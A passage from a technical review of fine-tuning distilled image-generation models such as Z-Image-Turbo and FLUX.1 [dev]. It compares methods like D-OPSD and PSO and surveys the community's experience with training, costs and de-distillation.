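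| Ordinary training on Z-Image | 100 | 0.055 | – | 3.35 | 5 |
| Ordinary training on Z-Image, then distillation | 8 | 0.102 | – | 3.34 | 887 |

Ordinary training barely brought Z-Image-Turbo's images closer to the subjects and badly damaged their quality. The same training on Z-Image reduced the distance to 0.055 and left quality at 3.35, but each image took 100 network runs instead of 8.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the users' complaint, but distillation is not the only difference between the two models, because Z-Image-Turbo has also been through reinforcement learning. The paper gives Z-Image's scores only after training, so we can't tell how much training changed them.

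The results for FLUX.2 [klein] are strangely similar to those for Z-Image-Turbo. Ordinary training left both models at a distance of 0.2212. Their quality scores before training were 3.5076 and 3.5088, and their scores on the other measures were nearly as close. Two models from different companies, with different sizes and step counts, should differ more. The paper doesn't mention the similarity, and it is safer to treat the two sets of LoRA results as one than as independent confirmation.

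### Moving a whole model towards anime

For full fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues used 25,000 anime images and ran 10,000 updates of 256 images each, so training went through each image about 100 times. They checked with GenEval whether the models could still generate images from ordinary prompts.

| Training | Distance | Quality | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo, untrained | 0.127 | 3.76 | 0.754 |
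| Ordinary training | 0.190 | 2.61 | 0.159 |
| PSO | 0.172 | 2.87 | 0.248 |
| D-OPSD | 0.109 | 3.84 | 0.717 |
| FLUX.2 [klein], untrained | 0.121 | 3.76 | 0.816 |
| Ordinary training | 0.257 | 2.50 | 0.111 |
| PSO | 0.219 | 2.81 | 0.241 |
| D-OPSD | 0.090 | 3.83 | 0.730 |
| Undistilled Z-Image, ordinary training | 0.084 | 3.38 | 0.658 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives a distance of 0.257 and a quality score of 2.50 for Z-Image-Turbo after ordinary training. Those are exactly the figures for FLUX.2 [klein], so they are probably a copying error. The table here uses the paper's main results.)

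After ordinary training on anime images, both distilled models produced outputs further from those images than before, and their GenEval scores fell sharply. The undistilled Z-Image's outputs moved closer to the anime images, and it still scored 0.658 on GenEval. It may also have lost some ability, but the paper doesn't give its score before training.

Z-Image-Turbo may still have been able to draw many objects despite its GenEval score of 0.159, because the benchmark may give no credit for blurred ones. Its score on DPG, a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, fell much less, from 84.8 to 70.0. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the smaller fall suggests that the pictures still contained much of what the prompts asked for.

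### Did the models fail to learn?

Jiang and colleagues tested every tuned student at its usual 4 or 8 steps. This shows whether a model has kept its speed, but not everything its weights have learned. They don't report a test with more steps and CFG.

This matters most for the full fine-tuning. The two models had trained on more than 2.5 million examples, counting repeats. That might have been enough to turn them into usable but slow anime models, or they might equally have been poor at every step count.

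The LoRA results are indirect evidence that a distilled model can learn a subject well enough for the likeness to show even in degraded few-step images. DreamBooth-style training left Z-Image-Turbo with images almost as poor as ordinary training did (2.56 against 2.42), but the distance was 0.090 instead of 0.221, and the likeness rating rose to 3.06. Blur alone therefore doesn't explain the larger distance after ordinary training. The paper doesn't explain why the two recipes differed so much.

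Jiang and colleagues found a contrasting result when they compared images using LPIPS, which is more sensitive to local detail and colour. Ordinary training brought Z-Image-Turbo much closer to its targets, reducing the LPIPS distance from 0.752 to 0.650, and DreamBooth-style training did only slightly better, at 0.642. The model may have learned colours and textures without learning the subject's identity, or blurred images may score well because they have no sharp details in the wrong places.

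The training settings may also have put ordinary training at a disadvantage. The paper lists one learning rate per model for each kind of test and doesn't describe tuning the rate for each method. Ordinary training might have done less damage at a lower rate.

An earlier experiment by Miao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Timestep-Distilled Diffusion Model Using Pairwise Sample Optimization*, has the same limitation. They used DreamBooth training to teach subjects to SDXL at 50 steps and SDXL Turbo at 4, then measured how closely the images resembled the subject. SDXL scored 0.610 and SDXL Turbo 0.151, where higher is better. DreamBooth thus failed on SDXL Turbo but worked fairly well on Z-Image-Turbo, at least for likeness.

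SDXL Turbo's images matched their prompts slightly better than SDXL's did (0.267 against 0.256), which is hard to reconcile with severely degraded pictures. The paper gives no scores for SDXL Turbo before training, so part of the gap in likeness may already have existed then.

### D-OPSD: learning from the model's own steps

Jiang and colleagues designed D-OPSD, short for on-policy self-distillation for diffusion models, to avoid both causes of the blur, the averaged target and the unfamiliar inputs. The method relies on the language model that many recent image models use to process the prompt, because related versions of these language models can also process images. When the researchers passed a prompt and a photograph through such a version, the image model could draw variations of the photographed subject without additional training.

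The same image model can therefore act as both teacher and student. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Encode the prompt alone for the student, and the prompt together with the image for the teacher.
2. Start from pure noise and run the student through its usual 4 or 8 steps, keeping every half-finished picture.
3. Have the teacher and the student each predict a velocity for each of those half-finished pictures.
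4. Adjust the student so that its predictions move closer to the teacher's.

The loss is

loss = average over steps of ‖student(z, s, prompt) − teacher(z, s, prompt and image)‖²

The training image changes only what the teacher predicts and never enters z. Because the teacher is a few-step model, its prediction from pure noise is already a fairly sharp picture, so the student doesn't learn to produce a blur. Afterwards the user discards the teacher and runs the student on text prompts as before.

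The teacher's weights are a very slow moving average of the student's. A frozen copy of the original model also worked as the teacher, but training collapsed when the researchers used the student's current weights instead.

D-OPSD did well in both kinds of test. Full fine-tuning with it lowered Z-Image-Turbo's GenEval score by only 0.037, although FLUX.2 [klein]'s score fell by 0.086. In a study with 100 prompts, raters also preferred D-OPSD's images to those from ordinary training, PSO and the models that had not been fine-tuned. Each update takes about twice as long as in ordinary training, so full fine-tuning took 1,918 GPU-hours instead of 1,066.

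D-OPSD can only teach a model what it can already draw when shown an example. Jiang and colleagues show a case where the teacher couldn't reproduce the subject from the photograph, and training failed. The method may therefore not help users with very unfamiliar subjects, which is when fine-tuning is most useful.

D-OPSD also needs a text encoder with a compatible counterpart that can read images. Even with Z-Image-Turbo, swapping in the image-reading version caused over-sharpened pictures, so D-OPSD combines that version's vision parts with the original language weights. SDXL and FLUX.1 use older text encoders, so D-OPSD in this form doesn't help people who want to train SDXL Turbo or FLUX.1 [schnell].

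### Pairwise sample optimization

Miao and colleagues proposed pairwise sample optimization (PSO), which works with older models too. It pairs each image from the user, the target, with one that the model has generated for the same prompt, the reference. In the simplest version, the training program adds noise to both images and measures how much the ordinary training error on each has fallen since training began:

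gain = old error − new error

loss = −log σ(β × [gain on target − gain on reference])

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the difference affects the loss. The loss falls when the model improves more on the user's image than on its own image. PSO trains the model only at the few noise levels it uses for generation.

The subtraction removes some of the incentive to blur. In the earlier example with images at −1 and +1, replacing a sharp output with a blur cut the average error from 2 to 1. If a blur does this for both the target and the reference, the two gains cancel and the loss doesn't change. If the error on the target falls from 2 to 1.5 while the error on the reference stays at 2, the gains differ by 0.5 and the loss falls. But a blur that resembles the user's images more than the model's own would still lower the loss.

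In the DreamBooth test, PSO raised SDXL Turbo's similarity score from 0.151 to 0.593 at four steps, close to SDXL's 0.610 at 50 steps. For this test, the researchers left out the old errors and added generated images of the same class, as in the original DreamBooth. They acknowledge that image quality still needs to improve for styles and subjects.

PSO did less well in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. With the small LoRA datasets, it came closer to the target images than any other method on Z-Image-Turbo, but it overfitted. The subject was recognisable, but the model often failed to put it in the scene the prompt described. When trained with PSO on the 25,000 anime images, the model lost most of its old abilities, though slightly less than with ordinary training.

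Miao and colleagues also trained models on a score instead of a set of photographs. The model generates two images per prompt, PickScore (a program that predicts which image people would prefer) scores both, and PSO trains on the ranked pair. SDXL Turbo's average PickScore at four steps rose from 22.22 to 22.71, above the 22.60 of an SDXL model tuned on human preferences and run at 50 steps.

Reinforcement learning works similarly, and Jiang and colleagues point out that it can preserve few-step generation because the model trains on its own output. *FewStepRL* (2026) applies it to few-step models. But reinforcement learning needs a score to train towards, and someone with twenty photographs of a friend usually has no program that can score the likeness. *ShortFT* (2025) also found that training few-step models towards a score worked less well than training the undistilled model, and attributed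 this to capacity lost in distillation.

### An outside test of D-OPSD and PSO

Sun and colleagues tested both methods on the two sizes of FLUX.2 [klein]. They trained a separate LoRA for each of 31 styles and generated 16 scenes in each style at four steps. Three vision-language models judged the images, first by scoring them from 1 to 4 and then by choosing between pairs. The table gives the results for the smaller model, with the judges in the same order in each cell.

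| Method | Score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.77 / 3.30 / 1.51 | 41% / 29% / 35% |
| PSO | 3.76 / 3.26 / 1.50 | 38% / 27% / 33% |
| D-OPSD | 3.56 / 3.55 / 2.02 | 57% / 67% / 65% |
| No training, simple description of the style in the prompt | 3.23 / 3.19 / 2.08 | 53% / 47% / 46% |

D-OPSD clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning in direct comparisons run by a team with no stake in the method, which is useful support for it. PSO did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. A model that was given a description of the style but not fine-tuned won more comparisons than either PSO or ordinary fine-tuning. For a style that words can describe, ordinary fine-tuning of a four-step model may therefore be worse than no fine-tuning.

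Sun and colleagues also saw blur and lost detail with all three training methods, including D-OPSD. In one example, a bowl of ramen became orange blobs. They were promoting their own way of describing styles in prompts and may have chosen striking failures, but the example suggests that D-OPSD preserves image quality less reliably than Jiang and colleagues' averages imply.

The first AI judge gave ordinary training a higher score than D-OPSD but chose D-OPSD in paired comparisons, which suggests that AI judges' scores can be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues used the same vision-language model for their likeness ratings, so small differences in those ratings probably mean little.

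### Training the base model and distilling again

If the undistilled model is public, a user can train it in the ordinary way and then distil the result. This separates learning new material from making the model fast, but the distillation usually takes far more compute than the training. Miao and colleagues put distilling SDXL with DMD2 at 3,840 GPU-hours, compared with a quarter of an hour to teach it one subject with DreamBooth.

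Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Z-Image and then distilled the result. Training a LoRA on a subject took 5 GPU-hours, and training a second LoRA to make the tuned model work in 8 steps took another 882. Distillation hardly changed quality, but it raised the distance to the subject from 0.055 to 0.102, so the images resembled the subject less. After full fine-tuning, distillation took another 2,054 GPU-hours and lowered the GenEval score from 0.658 to 0.608.

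D-OPSD reached a smaller distance than redistillation in the LoRA test and almost the same distance in the anime test, with higher quality in both and much less compute. The comparison is somewhat unfair to redistillation because the researchers used a public version of DMD instead of the recipe behind Z-Image-Turbo. Most of them belong to the team that made the model, but they wanted a comparison that outsiders could repeat. A developer with a better recipe might lose less in redistillation.

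A user may not need to distil each new model separately. *Z Image Fun Lora Distill* is a ready-made LoRA that lets Z-Image and models derived from it generate images in 8 steps without CFG. Its developers distilled Z-Image once, and users can combine the result with their own LoRAs. The model card reports a slight loss of quality and some changes in composition. An early version tended to produce blurry pictures at low noise levels because the developers had not trained it on some of the steps. The card gives no measurements of how well a tuned model keeps a particular subject.

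### Using a base model's LoRA on the distilled model

The cheapest option is to train a LoRA on the undistilled model and attach it to the existing fast one. Distillation has changed the weights by some amount D, and the LoRA changes them by BA, so the combined weights are

W + D + BA

The distilled model usually keeps its speed, because nobody trains it further. But because BA was fitted to W alone, it may not have the intended effect when D is present.

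In Jiang and colleagues' test, applying a LoRA trained on Z-Image to Z-Image-Turbo worked only partly. It lowered the distance from 0.237 to 0.159, while ordinary LoRA training on Z-Image reached 0.055 when Z-Image also generated the images. The likeness rating rose to only 1.85. As with FLUX.2 [klein], the model kept its speed but learned little of the subject.

The paper doesn't report trying the LoRA at different strengths, which would mean multiplying BA by a factor such as 1.5 or 2.5 before adding it. In a Hugging Face thread, *Best Practice for Z-Image Base vs Turbo LoRA Training and Generation*, one user found that such LoRAs had little effect on Turbo, while another got an excellent likeness but needed a strength of 2.5 or more. A higher strength might therefore have improved the measured transfer, perhaps while reducing quality.

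Miao and colleagues' results suggest that the distillation method matters too. They added distillation LoRAs to a version of SDXL already tuned on human preferences, which gives the same weights as adding the tuning to a distilled model. Preference tuning raised SDXL's PickScore from 22.30 to 22.60. With an LCM LoRA, the score rose from 21.85 to 22.32, so the improvement carried over in full. With a DMD2 LoRA, the tuned model scored 22.20, below the ordinary DMD2 student's 22.35.

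The second comparison is less controlled because the ordinary student was a complete distilled checkpoint, not SDXL with the DMD2 LoRA, so some of the drop may come from the LoRA version being weaker. Both tests also involve fine-tuning for general appeal, not for a particular subject.

### Changing only the first step

In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) changed only the first step of a few-step distilled model to get more varied images for training image classifiers. For each of 16,000 noise samples, they ran the undistilled base model partway without guidance and saved the unfinished image. They then trained a LoRA so that the distilled model could reach that image from the same noise in one step. The LoRA is active only for that step, and the unchanged distilled model finishes the image.

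Each noise sample has one fixed target for its prompt, so the model can learn to jump to a definite picture instead of an average.

The new first step reduced the number of network runs FLUX.2 [klein] needed from four to two. A classifier trained on the modified model's images recognised 43.8% of real photographs from 100 categories, compared with 17.1% for one trained on images from the original distilled model. Preparing the targets and training the LoRA took 5.7 GPU-hours. Keeping the LoRA on after the first step made the results worse.

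The method also improved SD-Turbo and Z-Image-Turbo, so three distilled models learned useful new behaviour from a LoRA and stayed fast. But this was variety that their base models already had, not a new face or product. Someone could in principle train the base on a new subject first and use that model to make the targets. Bartkowiak and colleagues didn't test this, and the unchanged later steps might redraw the subject's details incorrectly.

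### The missing experiment on guidance distillation

No comparable experiment appears to exist for a guidance-distilled model such as FLUX.1 [dev]. The best controlled evidence therefore covers only step distillation, even though the complaint that distilled models couldn't be fine-tuned properly became widespread because of FLUX.1. Jiang and colleagues' result for Z-Image-Turbo is very weak evidence about [dev], which has no few-step ability to lose.

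The closest studies address other questions. Ziv and Sharif include [dev] in a comparison of how models respond to the removal of unwanted concepts. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* starts from [dev] to make a faster model, not to teach it new images.

*FOCUS* (2025), a paper on drawing several subjects in one picture, fine-tuned [dev] with a range of settings. A score that predicts human preferences rose from 1.30 to 1.38 at one setting and fell to −0.80 at another, so training can improve [dev], but a bad choice of settings can ruin it. Undistilled models can also be sensitive to their settings, and researchers have no undistilled FLUX.1 to train for comparison.

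Researchers could get around this by making their own teacher-student pair from another model, for example by guidance-distilling SD3.5 Large with Meng and colleagues' fairly quick method. They could then train both models on the same images at several guidance values and test each with and without CFG. This would show how much of the trouble with [dev] could be due to guidance distillation, and would probably cost less than the full fine-tuning runs Jiang and colleagues have done.

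## What users and companies managed to train on FLUX.1

There is no controlled experiment on how well FLUX.1 [dev] can be trained, so the main evidence is what people managed to do with it. Users were training small LoRAs on it within two weeks of its release. Long training runs and full fine-tunes seem to have gone less well, but distillation is only one of several possible reasons.

### The claim that nobody could train it

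In August 2024, a claim spread through forums and chat groups that nobody could fine-tune the public FLUX.1 models because they were distilled. It is hard to trace who said it first. The argument appears in *Recommended setup for Flux-dev full fine-tune*, a GitHub thread in which a user of the training program SimpleTuner asked for a tested recipe. Someone replied that [dev] is a distilled model and that its size was not the only thing making it hard to tune.

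The reply objected to updating all the weights, but gave no failed run as evidence. It didn't say that training was impossible. It recommended LoKr, a relative of LoRA, and claimed that LoKr works with millions of images.

Other people worried about the licence. In the week of the launch, Diffusion Digest's *FLUX, Deepfake Porn Bill, OpenAI VOICE MODE, Midjourney v6.1* predicted that [dev]'s non-commercial terms might discourage people from building the large LoRA libraries that earlier models had. It did not mention distillation as an obstacle.

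The strongest version of the claim was wrong about [dev] within two weeks. The developer Ostris announced LoRA training for [dev] on a 24 GB graphics card in a post on X, which *flux 10 development tutorial for lora training* reproduces without a date. There was a video tutorial by 13 August. *Flux LoRA Training Tutorial by Araminta* (Harmeet, 2024) describes how the artist Araminta used Ostris's program, AI Toolkit, to train a FLUX LoRA on her own RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020.

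SimpleTuner probably supported FLUX.1 at about the same time. A later entry in SimpleTuner's *Releases* on training for Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux refers to the versions "from early August". By 16 August, the Chinese newsletter *今天没什么新闻* (2024) ("Not much news today") had linked to a guide for training [dev] LoRAs with SimpleTuner. It warned readers that they would have to rent a graphics card with enough memory.

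kohya's scripts, which many people already used for Stable Diffusion, followed within days. AINews' *super quiet day* (2024), an AI-written digest of forum posts, reported on 22 August that a user was training a FLUX LoRA with them on an RTX 3060. A screen capture from 24 August, *Kohya_ss GUI v24.2.0* (2024), shows a "Flux.1" checkbox in the scripts' graphical interface and a path to the [dev] weights.

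These dates show when the tools were in use, not when their developers first got them working, which may have been several days earlier.

### Faces, products and styles

Most early successes were narrow. AINews described a LoRA trained in an hour on ten selfies. A week earlier, its *not much happened today* (2024) had covered a LoRA trained on professional photographs that gave FLUX very realistic textures. Sinkin's early newsletter *flux just happened* showed LoRAs of a yellow sofa and a designer bag. *How to Fine-Tune a FLUX.1-dev LoRA with Code, Step by Step* trained the model on 20 phone pictures of a dog.

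*Flux Basics*, a set of notes from around August 2024, states that FLUX responds "very well" to LoRA training and can learn likenesses, concepts and even lettering from a small number of images. It also calls FLUX less flexible than SDXL for stylised pictures. That criticism describes the model before any fine-tuning, so a user who found a style hard to teach may have been starting further from it than with SDXL.

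These reports come from people who were pleased enough with their results to write about them, including some companies that sold training. They are good evidence that [dev] can learn a subject, but little evidence of how often training failed or whether an undistilled FLUX.1 would have learned the same subjects better.

Memory requirements fell quickly too. In *AI Toolkit*, Ostris gives a minimum of 24 GB of GPU memory and warns that fitting the model into that took a lot of compression and "tricks". But the user with the RTX 3060 needed only 9.7 GB, about the same as Hugging Face's tutorial ten months later. The tutorial made low-memory training easier to repeat and much faster on a good card.

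| LoRA training run on [dev] | Card | Peak memory | Updates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AINews, August 2024 | RTX 3060 | 9.7 GB | 4,000 | 20 hours (estimate) |
| AINews, August 2024 | RTX A4500 | 16 GB | 1,600 | 1 hour |
| Hugging Face, June 2025 | RTX 4090 | 9 GB | 700 | 41 minutes |
| Hugging Face, June 2025 | H100 | 37 GB | 700 | 20 minutes |

(The rows don't compare the cards fairly. The RTX 3060 trained on images of 1024 by 1024 pixels and Hugging Face's cards on smaller ones. The RTX 4090 also processed four images per update and the H100 only one.)

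Hugging Face trained its Mucha LoRA at a guidance value of 1 and generated images at 3.5, the combination that should largely avoid the conflict between ordinary training and built-in guidance. It judged the LoRA a success by eye. A commenter reported using the same code to train a LoRA on their own fractal art.

### Several subjects, distant styles and long runs

Users had more trouble training one model on several people because the faces tended to mix, which users call bleeding. In a post from 29 October, *FLUX De-Distilled and Anti-Bleeding Fine-Tuning / DreamBooth & LoRA Training Experiments*, MonsterMMORPG (2024) was still looking for a way to train several subjects without bleeding. A related post, *Thoroughly experimented with Fine-Tuning / DreamBooth training of Flux-dev-de-distill, PixelWave v03*, describes training on 28 photographs of the writer together with 28 of the actor Dwayne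 Johnson. The writer compared [dev] with a de-distilled version and with models that other users had already fine-tuned.

The writer was also testing for "class overwriting", in which a model that has learned one man starts to give every man the first man's face. Ruiz and colleagues had seen the same thing with dogs in undistilled models two years earlier, so bleeding on [dev] is a sign of distillation only if it is worse than on a comparable undistilled model. It was also not a permanent barrier, since by October 2025 NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Dreambooth LoRA Fine-tuning* presented training [dev] on several concepts at once as a standard exercise for owners of its DGX Spark desktop computer.

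Reports conflict on how well FLUX.1 learns art styles. One user said they couldn't train any painterly style into [dev], and blamed the lack of traditional art in the model's training data. Hugging Face, however, got a recognisable Mucha style after 700 updates. Mucha's posters are mostly clean outlines and flat colour, which may be easier for FLUX to learn than visible brushwork.

Missing training data would make a new style harder to learn whether or not the developer had distilled the model. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model trained on thousands of oil paintings mostly has to learn when to use that style, but one trained on very few has to learn what brushstrokes look like.

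There is less evidence about larger changes. One user who trained on about 25,000 emoji-style pictures got results that looked like noise. Distillation is an unlikely cause, because the theory predicts weak guidance or, for a few-step model, blur. Noise more often comes from a fault in the training script or a learning rate that is far too high.

It is also hard to find long runs on [dev] whose makers recorded the guidance value, the learning rate and the number of updates. Without those details, a model could have been ruined by gradual loss of guidance at a value of 3.5, by overfitting or by bad settings. Testing the damaged model with ordinary CFG, which can make up for lost guidance, would have helped distinguish these causes.

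### FLUX.1 Krea [dev]

Krea trained FLUX.1 Krea [dev] with help from Black Forest Labs to avoid the glossy "AI look" of earlier models, and the two companies released it in 2025. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that people rated its images about as highly as those of FLUX1.1 [pro], a paid Black Forest Labs model.

Krea started from flux-dev-raw, a checkpoint that Black Forest Labs supplied, rather than from the public [dev] checkpoint. According to a second-hand summary of Krea's account, *FLUX 1 Krea*, the raw checkpoint could produce very diverse images and was not "baked", meaning that nobody had yet tuned it towards a particular polished look.

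The raw checkpoint was still guidance-distilled. Krea wrote that it therefore used a custom loss to fine-tune the model directly on "a classifier-free guided distribution". This means Krea trained the model towards guided predictions instead of the ordinary averaged ones, so that training would not gradually remove the guidance. One way to do this is to add the missing guidance to the flow-matching target, as described earlier. Krea may have used a different method, since its description contains no formula and doesn't specify which model supplied the predictions with and without the prompt.

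Krea trained the model in two stages. It first fine-tuned the model on images its staff had picked by hand and on images generated by its own model, Krea 1. It then trained on human preferences. A Krea researcher said that fewer than a million examples were enough to significantly improve the look of a model's images, and that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number.

Krea's result is good evidence that guidance distillation doesn't prevent large changes to a FLUX model. According to Black Forest Labs' model card, the released model is itself guidance-distilled, so Krea also kept the faster generation. But Krea changed both the starting checkpoint and the loss, so it's unclear which mattered more. The loss might have worked on the public [dev] too, or ordinary training at a guidance of 1 might have done nearly as well on the raw checkpoint. Krea also changed the look of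 the pictures more than their subject matter, so its success doesn't show how well the method would teach the model a new domain.

Black Forest Labs' description suggests that the checkpoint mattered. The company wrote that it had provided a "flexible base model tailored for down-stream finetuning", which helped Krea achieve "previously unfeasible results". By 2025, the company had a version of FLUX.1 that it considered well suited to training, and it gave this version to Krea without publishing it. This version might not have existed in that form in August 2024.

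The raw checkpoint also points to an explanation that many discussions of distillation missed. Like many image models, [dev] was tuned further after pretraining, and this may have made it harder to fine-tune. One of Krea's researchers blamed preference tuning for FLUX's glossy skin and blurred backgrounds, and argued that collapsing a model's variety is an easy way to get perfect anatomy. A user who fine-tunes the model on grainy snapshots has to overcome that tuning, and would have to even if the model had never been distilled.

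A comparison by fal, a company that hosts image models and sells training on them, supports this a little. The company trained LoRAs of a face on both [dev] and Krea [dev]. The [dev] LoRA made the skin too shiny and added sharp creases that weren't in the photographs. The Krea [dev] LoRA kept the likeness better and placed the person in more varied scenes. Both models have 12 billion weights and are guidance-distilled, so neither size nor guidance distillation explains the difference. Later tuning is a more likely cause. However, fal was promoting Krea [dev] and showed only a few examples.

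Krea's training left the weights close enough to [dev]'s that, according to the company, some LoRAs made for [dev] worked on Krea [dev] without changes, though others had to be retrained.

### Adapters and full fine-tunes

If distillation makes [dev] hard to train, it should hinder long full fine-tunes more than small LoRAs, because training weakens the built-in guidance gradually. Users can also lower a LoRA's strength if it damages the images.

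Demand for LoRAs was high. Replicate, a company that rents out computing by the second, hosts Ostris's *flux-dev-lora-trainer*, a version of AI Toolkit for [dev]. Two undated readings of its public counter show 170,800 and 413,800 runs. People repeat runs with new settings and discard bad results, so there are fewer published models than runs. Even if only one run in ten produced a LoRA that somebody kept, the larger figure would mean about 41,000 LoRAs from a single service.

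Full fine-tunes are harder to count. Sinkin's list of three notable "finetune checkpoints" includes Flux.1 BNB NF4, which is a copy of FLUX compressed for cards with little memory, with no new training. File sizes don't help much either, because users can merge a LoRA into the model and save the result as a full-sized checkpoint, as Hugging Face's tutorial shows. Some users also fully fine-tune the model and then extract a LoRA from the difference because it is easier to share.

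Anyone comparing the numbers of adapters and checkpoints on a hosting site would therefore misclassify some of them. A comparison with SDXL would also need to allow for age, since SDXL came out a year before FLUX.1 and people had already built tools, captions and training sets for it.

Full fine-tunes of [dev] existed by late 2024. The writer who trained on Dwayne Johnson's photographs used PixelWave v03, which the post describes as fully trained by the community, and could fine-tune it further with kohya's scripts. In another report from this period, a user ran 16 full fine-tunes of [dev] on 15 photographs and found that they gave much better results than LoRAs, with less overfitting and bleeding. That result is harder to reconcile with the idea that full fine-tuning quickly ruins a distilled model.

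These were small runs on a single subject, and the user judged the results by eye. They suggest that updating all the weights is not harmful in itself. The number of updates, the learning rate and the guidance value probably matter more, which fits the theory.

### Size, cost and rounding errors

Several other factors could explain why FLUX.1 has many LoRAs and few large fine-tunes. The most obvious is its size. At two bytes each, its 11.9 billion weights take about 24 GB. The standard training algorithm, AdamW, keeps two more numbers for every weight it updates, normally at four bytes each, which adds about 95 GB. The total leaves out everything else that training has to store, but is already close to the 120 GB that Hugging Face estimated for full fine-tuning. No gaming card had that much memory in August 2024.

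Programmers reduced the memory requirement fairly soon. Storing the two extra numbers at lower precision cuts the memory they use by about 75%, and kohya's scripts began moving parts of the network on and off the card as needed. Users eventually reported full fine-tuning on cards with 6 GB. Memory is therefore a better explanation for a slow start than for a lasting shortage.

Long training runs remained expensive. *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL and Wasting 16k* is an account by the maker of bigASP, a well-known family of SDXL fine-tunes. It reports that the first two versions were trained on 30 million and 40 million examples, counting repeats, using a little less than a week on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre cards. At Replicate's price of $0.001525 per second for one H100, a full week on eight would cost about $7,400. FLUX.1's main network is more than four times the size of SDXL's.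 If the cost grew in proportion, the same run on FLUX.1 would take about a month and cost roughly $34,000, although cheaper rental is available. A 20-minute LoRA run at the same price costs less than $2.

A hobbyist can afford to train several bad LoRAs while looking for good settings, but few people can afford several failed large fine-tunes, so even a moderate risk of failure would deter people from attempting one. Distillation could have increased that risk, or only made people fear it more.

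Large runs can also go wrong on undistilled models such as SDXL. The bigASP maker planned to move to newer architectures "like Flux" for the third version, but first trained on SDXL once more because the old code was familiar and should have been easy. The maker calls the project tumultuous and refers in the title to wasting 16k. If this had happened on [dev], many readers would probably have blamed distillation.

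Rounding may also have damaged some full fine-tunes. Many trainers store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. An update of 0.00001, a typical size for cautious full fine-tuning, rounds to no change, so thousands of useful updates can be lost. LoRA is less affected because the numbers in its matrix B start at zero, where bfloat16 can represent much smaller changes.

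A technique called Kahan summation fixes this by saving the lost remainders and adding them once they are large enough. In July 2025, almost a year after the launch, a contributor proposed it for full fine-tuning of FLUX in kohya's scripts and reported much better image quality. Rounding errors may have caused some of the earlier disappointing results. They would make full fine-tuning look worse than LoRA, which is also the effect expected from distillation.

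### The licence and missing instructions

Ostris warns that anything people train on [dev] inherits its non-commercial licence. People made LoRAs anyway, so Diffusion Digest's prediction was mostly wrong about LoRAs. It may have been right about large fine-tunes, since someone who spends tens of thousands of dollars on training is more likely to need to earn the money back.

FLUX.1 [schnell] is a partial test of whether the licence was the only obstacle, because its own licence allows commercial use. If so, people with commercial plans should have trained [schnell] instead. This was unattractive because training [schnell] in AI Toolkit requires a special adapter and is "highly experimental", according to Ostris's instructions. Ostris recommends [dev] for the best quality. A writer of Hugging Face's tutorial told a reader that the method should work for [schnell], but that the loss might have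 to change because of the step distillation.

Some people trained [schnell] anyway. Sinkin's list includes Flux Unchained, a fine-tune of [schnell] that still ran in four steps. Its makers had either trained it lightly enough to keep that speed or found a way to preserve it. The fine-tune shows that the strongest claim was wrong about [schnell] too, but we can't conclude more without measurements of how much it learned and how much quality it lost.

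Most hobbyists would probably have preferred [dev] to [schnell] even if both models had been equally easy to train, because [dev] produced slightly better images and they had no need for [schnell]'s commercial licence. Low uptake of [schnell] would therefore be only weak evidence that step distillation makes training harder.

SD3.5 Large, available from October 2024, was undistilled, smaller than FLUX.1 and free for small businesses, and its developer had tried to make it easier to fine-tune. Makers of large fine-tunes had good reason to choose it if distillation and the licence were their main obstacles, but the bigASP maker named Flux as the kind of model to move to. People seem to choose a model largely for its image quality and the size of its community, and put up with its faults. Even an exact count of fine-tunes would therefore measure a model's popularity as well as how easy it is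 to train.

A lack of instructions made the other problems worse. The user who asked about full fine-tuning in the SimpleTuner thread had found "many conflicting claims" about settings and hardware, and didn't want to waste money on failed attempts. Black Forest Labs had not published the range of guidance values it used in the distillation, and knowing that range would have helped people choose a training setting. By contrast, Stability AI engineer Yeo Wang wrote a guide to the earlier Stable Diffusion 3 Medium that gave starting configurations for LoRA training and full fine-tuning, and explained how the model differed from its predecessors.

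Training [dev] at a guidance of 3.5 instead of 1 runs into a conflict between distillation and ordinary training. Instructions can keep people from making mistakes like this, but they can't remove the conflict.

At least some guides switched to undistilled models once they were available. NVIDIA's *Train a concept LoRA on FLUX.2 Klein with AI Toolkit* tells DGX Spark owners to download a FLUX.2 [klein] base checkpoint instead of [dev]. NVIDIA may have switched because the base is undistilled, but [klein] is also newer and smaller. In 2024, there was no undistilled FLUX checkpoint to download, and some users who wanted one tried to make it themselves.

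## Community projects that removed the distillation

By October 2024, FLUX.1 users could download several checkpoints whose makers had tried to undo the distillation. The makers didn't have the weights of [pro], so they had to reverse the distillation starting from the published models. Undoing guidance distillation takes a little algebra and a fairly short training run. Few-step distillation is harder to undo, because training has to remove it without also destroying what the model has learned.

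### Recovering ordinary guidance from [dev]

The Hugging Face user nyanko7, in *flux-dev-de-distill*, removed the built-in guidance from [dev] by running Meng and colleagues' method in reverse. Here [dev] is the teacher and runs once, with the guidance strength w as an input. The student starts with [dev]'s weights, except for those that handle the guidance input, which it doesn't have. It runs with and without the prompt, and ordinary CFG combines the two predictions. The model card gives no formula, but the description amounts to this loss:

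loss = average of ‖[uncond + w(cond − uncond)] − dev(z, s, prompt, w)‖²

Here cond and uncond are the student's own predictions, and w varies between 1 and 4.

In the running example, [dev] outputs 1.0 at w = 1 and 3.0 at w = 3.5. At w = 1 the CFG formula reduces to cond, so cond must be 1.0. At w = 3.5 the formula gives

uncond + 3.5 × (1.0 − uncond) = 3.0

which is true only if uncond is 0.2. Two outputs from [dev] are therefore enough to recover both of the lost predictions. The other strengths then follow. At w = 2, for instance, CFG gives 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.8, which is also what [dev] outputs.

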